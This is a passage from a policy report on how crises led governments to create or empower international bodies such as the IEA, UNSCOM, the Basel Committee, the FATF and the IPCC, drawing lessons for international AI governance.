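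The dispute is about what countries get in return for sharing samples. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries want drug makers to sign binding contracts before they receive pathogen data. African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that found them, and that any company wanting access sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Some argue that companies will get the genetic sequences anyway, which would leave countries with samples little to bargain with. Pakistan's delegate answered that getting the sequences anyway is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

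By September 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began, much of the urgency had gone, and negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by an advocacy group for developing countries, reports general agreement that there was no reason to rush.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and ended its participation in the treaty talks. That July, his government rejected the amended Regulations, citing national sovereignty. The WHO lost its largest government donor when the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

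### Why the larger shock brought less

The size of a crisis does not predict how much power an organization gains from it.

| Shock | Text available at the time | Weakness exposed | What governments agreed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Many countries could not handle such an accident alone | Non-binding guidelines | About five years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines | Neighbours got no warning | Two conventions on warning and help | Five months |
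| Iraq, 1991 | Unused clause on special inspections | Inspectors saw only declared material | Optional protocol with wider access | Six years |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision under way since 1995 | Only three diseases on the list | Duty to report any serious outbreak | Two years |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Regulations of 2005, but no draft treaty | No access to outbreak sites, unequal vaccine supply | Modest amendments, and a treaty not yet in force | Over four years for the amendments |

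The weak result after COVID-19 is better explained by what governments would have had to give up than by the blame many people placed on the WHO. Blame alone cannot explain it, because critics also blamed the IAEA for missing Iraq's programme, and the IAEA gained authority. Early warning of a nuclear accident causes the sender some embarrassment and helps everyone else. A fair division of vaccines requires rich countries and their companies to hand over scarce products when their own citizens want them most. Access to outbreak sites would have exposed China, and any other country where a disease emerged, to foreign investigators.

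An existing draft also helps governments finish before attention fades. The 1986 conventions and the 2005 Regulations were both largely revisions of existing work, and governments completed them while the crisis behind each was recent. The Pandemic Agreement had no existing text to build on, and it has moved more slowly from adoption toward entry into force than the COVID-19 amendments, which did.

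The crisis also has to expose a weakness that the proposed power would fix. Delegates could see how a longer list of diseases or a duty to give warning would have helped in the last emergency. After COVID-19, governments disagreed about whether the main failure was secrecy, slow national responses or unequal supply, and each would need a different remedy.

All five crises fell within the field of an existing organization, so they cannot show that governments need one to respond. The IAEA did help governments respond, because it could bring experts together within weeks, had staff to prepare texts and could call a special session of its General Conference to approve the results.

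The consent of the great powers mattered most when new rules would have applied to them. The amended Health Regulations took effect without the United States, but they do not bind it. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union pressed for rigorous inspections that would fall mainly on other countries, and the burden of the Additional Protocol of 1997 also fell mainly on states without nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have to start with the United States and China. After an AI accident, those two governments might quickly accept a duty to warn others, especially if officials had already drafted the text. The IAEA's history gives much less reason to expect them to let inspectors into their own data centres.

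## Bodies created within months of a shock

Governments could turn to the IAEA when Chernobyl exploded, but in two other crises they had no suitable organization and quickly created one. The International Energy Agency (IEA) began work eleven months after the United States proposed it. The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) made its first inspection sixty-seven days after the Security Council called for it. The IEA's members joined by choice, whereas UNSCOM worked in a country that had just lost a war.

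### The oil embargo

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers began to cut their output from about 20.8 to 15.8 million barrels a day. They also stopped nearly all sales to the United States and embargoed several other countries, hoping to change these countries' policies on Israel. By January 1974 the official price of a barrel had risen from $2.59 to $11.65.

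Most of the large oil importers belonged to the OECD, which had emergency rules for its European members. Those members were supposed to hold enough oil for ninety days and could share it in a shortage. According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, they actually held about seventy days' worth. Sharing required a unanimous decision, and no government formally proposed it. Ulf Lantzke, later the IEA's first executive director, thought the decisive reason was a lack of information, though some governments also trusted the market or feared offending the exporters.

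### From a speech to an agency

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 1973 | Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposes an "Energy Action Group" |
| 9 January 1974 | President Nixon sends letters calling a conference |
| 11–13 February 1974 | Thirteen countries meet at the Washington Energy Conference |
| March to November 1974 | A drafting group works in Brussels |
| 15 November 1974 | The OECD Council creates the IEA |
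| 18 November 1974 | Sixteen states sign the treaty, and the Governing Board meets |
| 19 January 1976 | The treaty enters into force |

Nixon wrote to the heads of both oil-exporting and oil-importing states, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, but only importers came to Washington. The American delegation offered to share some US oil in an emergency. The ministers discussed options ranging from a separate agency to no new body at all. Rather than founding an organization, they settled on a coordinating group to continue the work, which France would not support.

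The other twelve countries went on to Brussels, where Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined them. The group wrote a decision for the OECD Council to adopt, which would legally establish the agency within the OECD, and a treaty setting out the members' duties. The negotiators wanted a treaty because the OECD's non-binding recommendation on oil stocks had failed in 1973.

France could still have blocked the first text, since the OECD Council acts unanimously. But OECD rules let a member abstain, and the decision then passes without applying to that member. The other governments were unsure until shortly before the vote whether the decision would pass. France then abstained, along with Finland and Greece.

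### What saved time

The sixteen signatories applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, as far as their existing laws allowed. Governments had started the GATT in much the same way. The treaty gave signatories until 1 May 1975 to ratify. This was too short, so the Board kept granting extensions. Without provisional application, the agency would have had to wait fourteen months or use an interim body like PICAO. The Board also adopted the whole programme as its own decision, which was binding under OECD rules. Japan relied on that decision instead of ratifying the treaty.

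The OECD contributed offices, legal status and staff who knew oil statistics. Its officials also took part in the negotiations at the governments' invitation, according to *The Making of Global Governance*. Some in the OECD suggested that, in return, the agency's secretariat should answer to the OECD's secretary-general and its budget should require unanimous approval from the OECD Council. The founders rejected most of this because it would have given governments outside the agency a say in running it.

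A host organization was useful but probably not essential. If France had blocked the decision, the sixteen could have added clauses to the treaty and founded an independent agency, though they would have had to find a building and recruit staff.

The negotiators built on earlier work. In the summer of 1973, before the embargo, an OECD group had begun to discuss an oil-sharing scheme that would include the United States and Canada. The IAEA's accident guidelines gave negotiators a similar starting point in 1986. Many of the same people also stayed involved. Étienne Davignon, a Belgian diplomat, led the Brussels group for most of its existence and then chaired the International Energy Agency's Board for two years.

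Having few, similar founders also helped. All were industrial market economies worried about their oil supply. They did not try to satisfy everyone. Norway, which had its own oil, could not accept the sharing rules, so the agency signed a separate agreement with it in February 1975. Under it, Norway decides in each emergency whether to contribute, and otherwise takes part almost like a member.

The task was also specific. The treaty has detailed rules for an oil emergency but only broad aims for reducing dependence on oil, which the Board turned into a programme in 1976. The programme was harder to agree on than the emergency rules. Canada, and later Australia, refused a chapter under which members would treat one another's energy investors no worse than their own. If the founders had insisted on settling such questions in 1974, they might have lost Canada or missed their November date.

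### The powers members accepted

Each member had to hold oil stocks equal to sixty days of net imports, a figure the agency later raised to ninety. It had to keep a plan ready for cutting consumption by 7 or 10 percent, or more in a severe shortage. It also had to share oil with the other members when the emergency system came into operation, and to supply information it collected from oil companies.

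The founders had seen the OECD scheme fail for lack of a unanimous vote, so they let the agency's staff start the process. If the staff find that the shortfall has reached a level fixed in the treaty, the Board must meet within days and sharing begins. Governments kept a final political check, but they no longer had to agree before the process could start.

Most other decisions need a majority of votes, and countries that use more oil have more votes. The Board has rarely counted votes and normally works by consensus, but members know roughly how a vote would go and seldom hold out for a position that would lose.

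By 1994 the staff had never triggered the sharing system. When war with Iraq approached in January 1991, the Board instead adopted a looser plan to put 2.5 million barrels a day on the market. Each country could contribute through a mix of releasing stocks and saving oil. The automatic trigger may have reassured members that the others would share, but we cannot tell from its record whether governments would obey it in a severe shortage.

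### Who stayed outside

France pursued talks between oil producers and consumers. In March 1975 the IEA's Board recommended that the United States, Japan and the European Community accept a French invitation to prepare such a conference, according to a second State Department *Editorial Note*. Although the agency has its headquarters in Paris, France stayed outside it for almost eighteen years. It took part in the emergency plan of 1991 as a non-member and joined in 1992.

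Countries outside the OECD had no such choice, because only OECD members can join the agency. The founders never considered admitting the oil exporters, and in 1974 few people saw a reason to admit China or India. Johnson's *An Abdication of Global Governance?* attributes this gap to the hurried use of the OECD as host. In 2015 the agency created a looser "association" status, which lets countries cooperate with it without being members. The World Economic Forum's *The 1973 energy crisis sparked the idea for establishing the IEA* (2022) lists China, India and Brazil among the countries that hold this status. As of 2022, the membership rule that had saved time in 1974 still excluded some of the largest oil consumers.

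### Disarming Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal cease-fire by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept "unconditionally" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also ordered the creation of a special commission that could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others the commission chose. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme.

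The cease-fire would begin only when Iraq accepted the Council's terms, and the Council would keep its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, until it agreed that the disarmament work was complete. Iraq accepted the terms three days later. The resolution allowed ninety days to plan and set up the commission, not counting the time the Council took to approve the plan. UNSCOM started inspecting chemical weapons on 9 June and missiles on 30 June.

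UNSCOM didn't have to negotiate a statute or wait for a parliament to approve one. It also avoided most recruitment because governments lent it weapons and intelligence experts and paid for them, according to the Arms Control Association.

Iraq's acceptance was not freely given, and the inspectors repeatedly needed outside force to do their work. According to the United Nations chronology of the commission, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in June 1991 to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraq held a team in a parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. The team left with the papers after the Council's president threatened enforcement. In January 1993, Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, but gave way after American, British and French air raids.

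UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons and their production equipment, but it was slower to uncover Iraq's biological programme. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme, and admitted to an offensive one only in July 1995, after UNSCOM had collected evidence that Iraq could not refute. In August the head of Iraq's weapons industries fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. This partly supports Donald Mahley's argument in 2001 that inspectors would struggle to find biological weapons, since UNSCOM needed four years to get an admission even with a right to go anywhere. But UNSCOM did eventually expose the programme, and in 1996 it supervised the destruction of the main factory.

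### How UNSCOM ended

The pressure on Iraq weakened when the permanent members of the Security Council stopped agreeing. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament, while France and Russia increasingly wanted to lift the sanctions. Any permanent member could block a decision that the work was complete, so Iraq also had reason to doubt that further cooperation would get the sanctions lifted.

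In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff for a week and declared a group of "presidential sites" off limits. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for visiting them, and inspectors entered all eight sites by April 1998. That October Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. It had accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the commission's use of borrowed intelligence experts made the charge harder to dismiss.

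In December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had broken its promise of full cooperation. Critics accused him of serving American policy. According to the Acronym Institute, he replied that his report "danced to no one's tune". The inspectors left Iraq just before four days of American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

The Security Council took a year to agree on a successor to UNSCOM. The Washington Institute says the drafters softened a British and Dutch proposal to meet French and Russian concerns. Russia, France, China and Malaysia still abstained in December 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*. The five permanent members had been united enough in 1991 to start inspections within weeks, but UNSCOM's authority depended entirely on their agreement, and it had nothing else to rely on once they disagreed.

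The Council had also limited the task to Iraq. It described the country's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction and a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, but the resolution set up no organization for either aim.

### Whether governments could move as fast on AI

UNSCOM is a poor model for regulating the countries that lead in AI, because the United States and China have vetoes on the Security Council and no one can impose cease-fire terms on them. The Council could in principle send AI inspectors to a weaker country, but UNSCOM's history suggests that they would remain only as long as the permanent members agreed.

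The IEA is a more encouraging precedent because its largest members, including the United States, accepted binding duties themselves. Storing oil cost them money, but it made each of them safer and gave no advantage to a rival within the group. A limit on AI models would require a leading country to hold back in a field where it competes with other members. The IEA's founders never had to agree to that kind of restraint, so their speed is weak evidence that governments could agree to it quickly.

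Governments might copy the IEA for a narrower purpose. After a serious AI incident, a group of allies could agree to warn one another, test models by common methods and lend experts to a member under attack. They could use an existing organization's staff and apply the agreement provisionally. Such a group could be useful without China, just as the IEA could store and share oil without the exporters. It would still need a sponsor, and the United States, which sponsored the IEA in 1974, currently rejects international regulation of AI.

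The IEA's trigger resembles the capability thresholds in the September 2026 call, which would prompt a meeting of governments. If governments fix the threshold in advance, they do not have to argue during a crisis about whether to meet. The IEA's staff can calculate an oil shortfall from the deliveries and stocks that members must report, but an AI agency would first need a measure of dangerous capability that its members accept, and access to the models to apply it.

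## Financial networks that became standard-setters

In the second half of 1974, while sixteen governments were finishing the IEA's treaty, the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee on bank supervision without a treaty. Most of the world's financial centres now apply its rules on how much capital banks must hold. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, also began without a treaty, as did the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for risks to the whole financial system.

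### The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. The banking day had ended in Germany, but it was still morning in New York, and several banks that had paid Herstatt in German marks did not receive the dollars they were due in return. Franklin National Bank in New York collapsed later that year. Central bank governors already met regularly in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. According to the BIS's *History*, the two failures prompted the governors to act.

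The new committee, now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, first met in February 1975, eight months after Herstatt closed. The BIS provided a secretariat, and the members were officials who supervised banks in their own countries, so the committee needed no ratification.

The Committee's first paper, the 1975 Concordat, divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign offices. A foreign branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the parent's home supervisor was mainly responsible for supervising its solvency. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so the host country's supervisor took the lead. This division left gaps. In 1982 Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed along with a Luxembourg holding company that neither country had supervised properly, and the Committee revised the Concordat the next year.

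### The capital accord of 1988

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, notes that several countries' reports on their capital requirements were among the first papers the Committee received, and that the countries' methods varied considerably. The Committee did not agree on a common measure until 1988.

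The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 pushed supervisors to act by showing that large banks had too little capital for the risks they were taking. Supervisors also wanted a common standard because a bank with less capital can lend more cheaply, which puts a strict regulator's banks at a disadvantage. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint standard. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee then faced the prospect that their banks would have to meet it in New York and London. The Committee published a draft for all its members that December, and the governors approved the accord in July 1988.

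The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, the total of their loans and investments after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

| Bank lends $100 million to | Weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | None |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home buyers, secured by mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
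| A private company | 100% | $8 million |

The weights were crude, since the best and worst companies had the same weight, but supervisors in different countries could now compare banks. Members had until the end of 1992 to comply. According to the Basel Committee's account of its history, virtually all countries with active international banks eventually introduced the rules, though most had no seat on the Committee.

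### How a Basel standard becomes law

The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". ICAO's standards also reach airlines through national law, but they rest on a treaty. A Basel standard rests only on the members' promise to adopt it. Britain's adoption of the last part of Basel III, the package that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, shows the steps:

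1. The Committee publishes a draft, normally takes comments for 90 days, and agrees on a text by consensus. A group of central-bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions. The Committee completed most of this part in 2017.
2. Members commit to put the text into their domestic rules by a set date, in this case 1 January 2023.
3. The national regulator drafts its own version. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, consulted banks in 2022 and published near-final rules in 2023 and 2024.
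4. The regulator issues binding rules under powers that parliament has already given it. The British authority did this in January 2026, and the Treasury arranged to repeal the older provisions that the rules replace.
5. National supervisors enforce the rules. A British bank that breaks them has to answer to the British authority, not to anyone in Basel.

The British rules take effect on 1 January 2027, four years after the date the Committee set, and those on banks' own models of market risk follow in 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes a one-year delay announced in January 2025 partly to uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards.

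Since 2012 the Committee has also sent teams of supervisors from other members to compare each country's rules with the agreed text. They had reviewed every member's capital rules by 2016, and many members corrected their rules during the reviews. But the reviewers can only publish a grade. In 2014 they rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty.

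### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, the seven largest rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989, when they were worried about profits from the drug trade. Its first members were the G7 countries, eight other countries and the European Commission. By April 1990 it had written Forty Recommendations, which said that governments should make laundering drug money a crime and that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. It later extended the recommendations to other crimes and to the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

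The FATF checks a country's compliance through a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries read its laws, visit the country and publish a report. Since 2013 the evaluators have given separate grades for the laws on paper and for how well they work. The FATF has about forty members, but regional bodies carry out similar evaluations, so the system covers more than 200 countries and territories.

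In 2000 the FATF started to publish a list of countries it considered uncooperative, including many that did not belong to it. It examined 47 countries and territories over two years and listed 23 of them, among them Russia, Israel, the Philippines and several small island states. It had removed all 23 from the list by October 2006, after they changed their laws or closed the banks in question.

The FATF now keeps two lists. A country with a poor evaluation usually gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, it agrees on an action plan and goes on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and the FATF asks all governments to take measures against these countries.

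### Whether listing works

The evidence that listing changes laws is fairly strong. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF required. The effect was greater in countries that depended more on international finance. This supports the idea that governments respond to what banks and investors might do, not only to embarrassment.

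Studies disagree more about how grey listing affects flows of money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

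The two results measure different things, and a fall in the number of payments could mean a small or a large fall in their value. The IMF estimate is very large for a list that does not by itself prohibit any transaction. Countries on the grey list often have other problems that deter investors, such as corruption or political instability, and their effects are hard to separate from that of the listing. It seems safer to conclude that listing has a real cost than to rely on the size of either estimate.

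Changing the law is also easier than reducing crime. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still did not use them effectively. A government that wants to leave the list can pass a law in weeks, but training police and prosecutors to use it takes years.

### From Forum to Board

By the late 1990s, separate groups of officials were writing rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 spread across all three, and BIS historians credit it with prompting governments to create the Financial Stability Forum. The G7's finance ministers and central-bank governors set up the Forum in February 1999, as Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, had proposed. It brought together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and the existing standard-setters.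 It had a small staff at the BIS and could do little more than discuss risks and urge others to act.

The Forum did not prevent the crisis of 2007–09, but governments enlarged it rather than replacing it. In London on 2 April 2009, G20 leaders relaunched it as the Financial Stability Board. All G20 countries became members, including large developing economies such as China, India and Brazil, and leaders endorsed a charter that September. Members promised to apply international standards, undergo peer reviews and let the IMF and World Bank assess their financial systems.

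The FSB worked for almost four years without legal personality, hosted by the BIS, before it became an association under Swiss law in January 2013. Its decisions still do not bind members. Since 2011 it has published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators require these banks to hold extra capital.

### Why voluntary rules spread

These networks depend on powers their members already have. The people who agree on a Basel standard can often write it into binding rules themselves, and can fine or restrict a bank that ignores it. A diplomat who signs a treaty usually has to persuade a separate ministry and a parliament to carry it out.

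A shared technical language helped too. Before 1988, two supervisors could both call a bank well capitalized and mean different things. Once they used the same capital ratio, they could compare banks and notice when another country was being lenient. Peer reviewers also need a shared measure, because they cannot grade compliance with a rule that each country interprets in its own way.

Market pressure led countries that had no say in the rules to adopt them. Banks from outside the Group of Ten wanted to open branches in New York and London and to borrow from banks there, which was easier if their home regulators followed the Basel rules. The FATF's lists create similar pressure, because a bank in Manila or Karachi needs larger foreign banks to handle its dollar payments. The pressure is much weaker on countries that host the main financial centres, since few others can shut them out without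 harming themselves.

### Poorer countries and the rules

Poorer countries' main complaint is that they have to follow rules they did not write. As late as 2001, the Basel Committee's thirteen member countries were all rich, and twelve were in Europe or North America (Basel Committee, 2001). The rules in the 1988 accord also favoured insiders. Banks needed no capital against a loan to an OECD government, but they needed the full 8 percent against a foreign-currency loan to any other government, however careful that government was with its money.

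The Committee dropped this distinction in its next accord, Basel II. It now has members from 28 jurisdictions, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, but South Africa is still its only African member. It also consults non-members, and supervisors from 140 countries endorsed its 1996 report on cross-border banking. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that it rarely puts the least developed countries on the grey list, and gives them more time to improve before it does. These changes make the rules less harsh for outsiders but don't give them a vote.

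### Basel III in 2026

Implementation of the final part of Basel III is late. The Basel Committee's figures show that three quarters of its members had published rules adopting it by 30 September 2026, but only 47 percent had all of it in effect. About 85 percent were applying the new rules on credit risk, compared with just over 40 percent for market risk (the risk of trading losses). The Committee expects nearly all members to finish by the first half of 2027. Its figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its information since 2021.

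The market risk rules are furthest behind because each large financial centre has been waiting for the others. The EU has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025 but postponed the market risk rules for two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary adjustments, including a multiplier to offset the increase in affected banks' capital requirements. The adjustments are meant to last three years from January 2027, subject to review by the European Parliament and the member governments. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives delays in other major jurisdictions as the reason. Competition between financial centres, which had pushed supervisors towards a common rule in 1988, now gave them a reason to delay.

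The United States has been the largest source of uncertainty. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that they expected to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Banks lobbied hard against the proposal, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026), and the regulators replaced it in March 2026. The new package, together with changes to stress tests, would reduce the largest banks' requirements by an estimated 4.8 percent, according to a memo to the Federal Reserve's board by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. The board scheduled its final vote for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's (2026) investor newsletter, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

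Much of the 4.8 percent reduction comes from changes to American rules, namely the stress tests and a surcharge on the biggest banks that had gone beyond the Basel minimum. The Basel part of the package would, on its own, raise requirements by 1.4 percent, so the 4.8 percent is not a direct measure of how far the United States has weakened Basel III. The memo describes the Basel part as generally consistent with the international text, but its trading rules depart from that text by giving banks more credit for diversification and more room to use their own models.

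### Whether banks control their regulators

Critics have long argued that banks have captured the Basel Committee, so that it serves them rather than the public. Their best example is Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004 after almost six years of preparation and extensive consultation with the industry. Basel II let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were, and therefore how much capital they needed. The Committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in the results. Its 2017 reforms limit how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirements.

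In *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), Kevin Young found that banks lobbying over Basel II had excellent access to the Committee but often failed to get what they asked for. Supervisors also need information from banks to write workable rules, so close contact does not prove capture. The American reversal suggests that lobbying may matter more at home, after the Committee has agreed on a text. Banks can then warn their own government that foreign competitors will get easier terms.

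The standards still seem to have made banks safer. Aiken and colleagues report that large American banks have added over a trillion dollars in capital since the financial crisis, more than doubling what they held. Basel III is only part of the reason, since the United States also introduced its own stress tests and surcharges.

### What an AI network would lack

Governments could form a network of AI regulators without a treaty, and they already have a network of national AI safety institutes. But some of these institutes can test models without being able to order companies to change them, so they could not turn a common standard into law as bank supervisors do. The institutes also lack an equivalent of the capital ratio that bank supervisors use.

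American participation would be harder to replace. In 1987 the United States and Britain could press other countries to accept a standard because foreign banks needed access to New York and London. The United States has a similar position in AI, but its government opposes common rules. Other governments could still agree on rules for models sold in their own markets, but they would then have the same worry about competition that led Britain and the EU to delay parts of Basel III.

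## How two UN bodies created the IPCC

The push for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) came from the staff of international organizations, above all the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whereas national officials created the Basel Committee and the FATF for their own use. In 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed a new international body on climate. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, founded the IPCC based on an American plan.

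Because the IPCC only reviews research and makes no rules, its parent organizations could create it by resolution, without a treaty.

### From Villach to an advisory group

In 1985 UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, brought climate scientists together in Villach, Austria. The scientists attended as individuals, not as government representatives. They agreed that the world would probably warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history. Earlier forecasts had concentrated on carbon dioxide. When the scientists included other gases, they expected a warming effect equal to that of doubled carbon dioxide by about 2030, according to Hecht and Tirpak, in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995).

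Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who ran UNEP, wanted a climate treaty. He had just helped bring about a convention on the ozone layer and hoped to repeat that success. After the Villach conference, he asked the WMO and the scientific unions for their views and wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action.

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases with six members, two from each sponsor. The fullest history of these years is *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997) by Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC as an analyst. He thinks the sponsors designed the group in a hurry. It had no money, no specific questions to answer and no duty to report to governments. One member raised foundation money for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Ten years later,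 Agrawala considered the scientific basis for such a general limit still doubtful. The group met for the last time in 1990.

### Why the United States changed its mind

A board of US government agencies debated Tolba's letter during 1986. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies, and most agencies opposed treaty talks. The Department of Energy objected to the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department may also have resented the competition, since its own climate assessment needed many of the same scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but suggested that governments first assess the science together.

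All the agencies could accept an assessment run by governments. Hecht and Tirpak, both EPA officials, write that some saw it as a way to "buy time", while others expected it to build support for a treaty, as scientific assessments had done for ozone.

In June 1987, under strong American influence, the WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change, and UNEP's governing body soon agreed. American officials drafted a detailed plan but never formally submitted it, partly because their own representative at the WMO resisted the idea. The WMO sent governments a slightly modified version in March 1988, and the IPCC first met that November.

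Agrawala points out that the WMO had already acted in 1987, so the IPCC did not originate in the hot summer of 1988 or that June's Toronto conference, as some accounts claim. The conference called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. He attributes the American proposal to Tolba's activism, dissatisfaction with the advisory group, and the need for a compromise among divided agencies. The United States and the WMO reportedly also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling the climate issue as he had controlled ozone.

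The political scientist Tana Johnson gives the UN staff more credit in *The Making of Global Governance*. In her account, they launched the advisory group without waiting for governments, so the United States could no longer keep climate change a domestic matter. It then preferred a panel of governments to leaving the issue to independent scientists.

The two accounts overlap, since both start with Tolba and mention the advisory group. Agrawala better explains why agencies with opposite aims supported the same plan, while Johnson better explains why a sceptical administration did not refuse it. But the advisory group had no money, which made it a weak threat, and Hecht and Tirpak trace the American proposal to Tolba's letter and his campaign for a treaty. The administration was probably more worried about possible treaty talks than about the group.

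Skodvin adds in *Origin and Design* that the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of climate policy. It later chaired the panel's working group on policy responses and reportedly used the position to argue that further action was not urgent.

### What governments and scientists each control

| | Advisory group, 1986 | IPCC, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six scientists | Governments |
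| Answers to | Nobody formally | Its member governments |
| Subject | No specific questions | Climate science, impacts and policy responses |
| Money | None of its own | A trust fund, with contributions from governments and the parent bodies |

The IPCC's member governments decide which reports to commission and when. They and other organizations nominate experts, and the heads of the working groups choose the writing teams. Outside experts review the draft chapters, then governments and the same experts review them again. For one of the 1995 reports, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round of review.

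The scientists control the chapters, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every government present has to accept the wording. The panel wrote this procedure into its rules in 1993.

The parent organizations also lent staff. N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to the WMO, helped draft the 1987 resolution and became the panel's secretary. By 1997 the panel still had fewer than eight professional staff, and it spent almost half of its trust fund on travel for experts from developing countries.

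Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who first chaired the panel, defended its size and complexity by saying that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and officials had taken no part. The number of non-OECD countries at the panel's full sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Jean Ripert, who chaired the later climate treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Attendance did not bring equal influence, however, because the reports still relied heavily on data from a few rich countries.

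Governments' control over the summaries made the work slower and the language more cautious. Small island states want strong warnings, while oil producers want more emphasis on uncertainty. A British diplomat recalled that the session approving the first assessment in 1990 ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other around the podium. Agrawala found the panel's conclusions vaguer than those of the 1987 workshops but easier to defend scientifically. He suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not delay them.

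The first assessment took less than two years, but later ones have taken longer as the panel has added rules to protect itself from accusations of political influence. Governments have also begun to fight over the timetable. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when to publish the next three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group wants all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

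One practical reason to wait is that the panel chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that governments had to decide by the end of 2026 if they wanted the reports in 2028. In early December they put off the decision again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

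### How often officials help create new organizations

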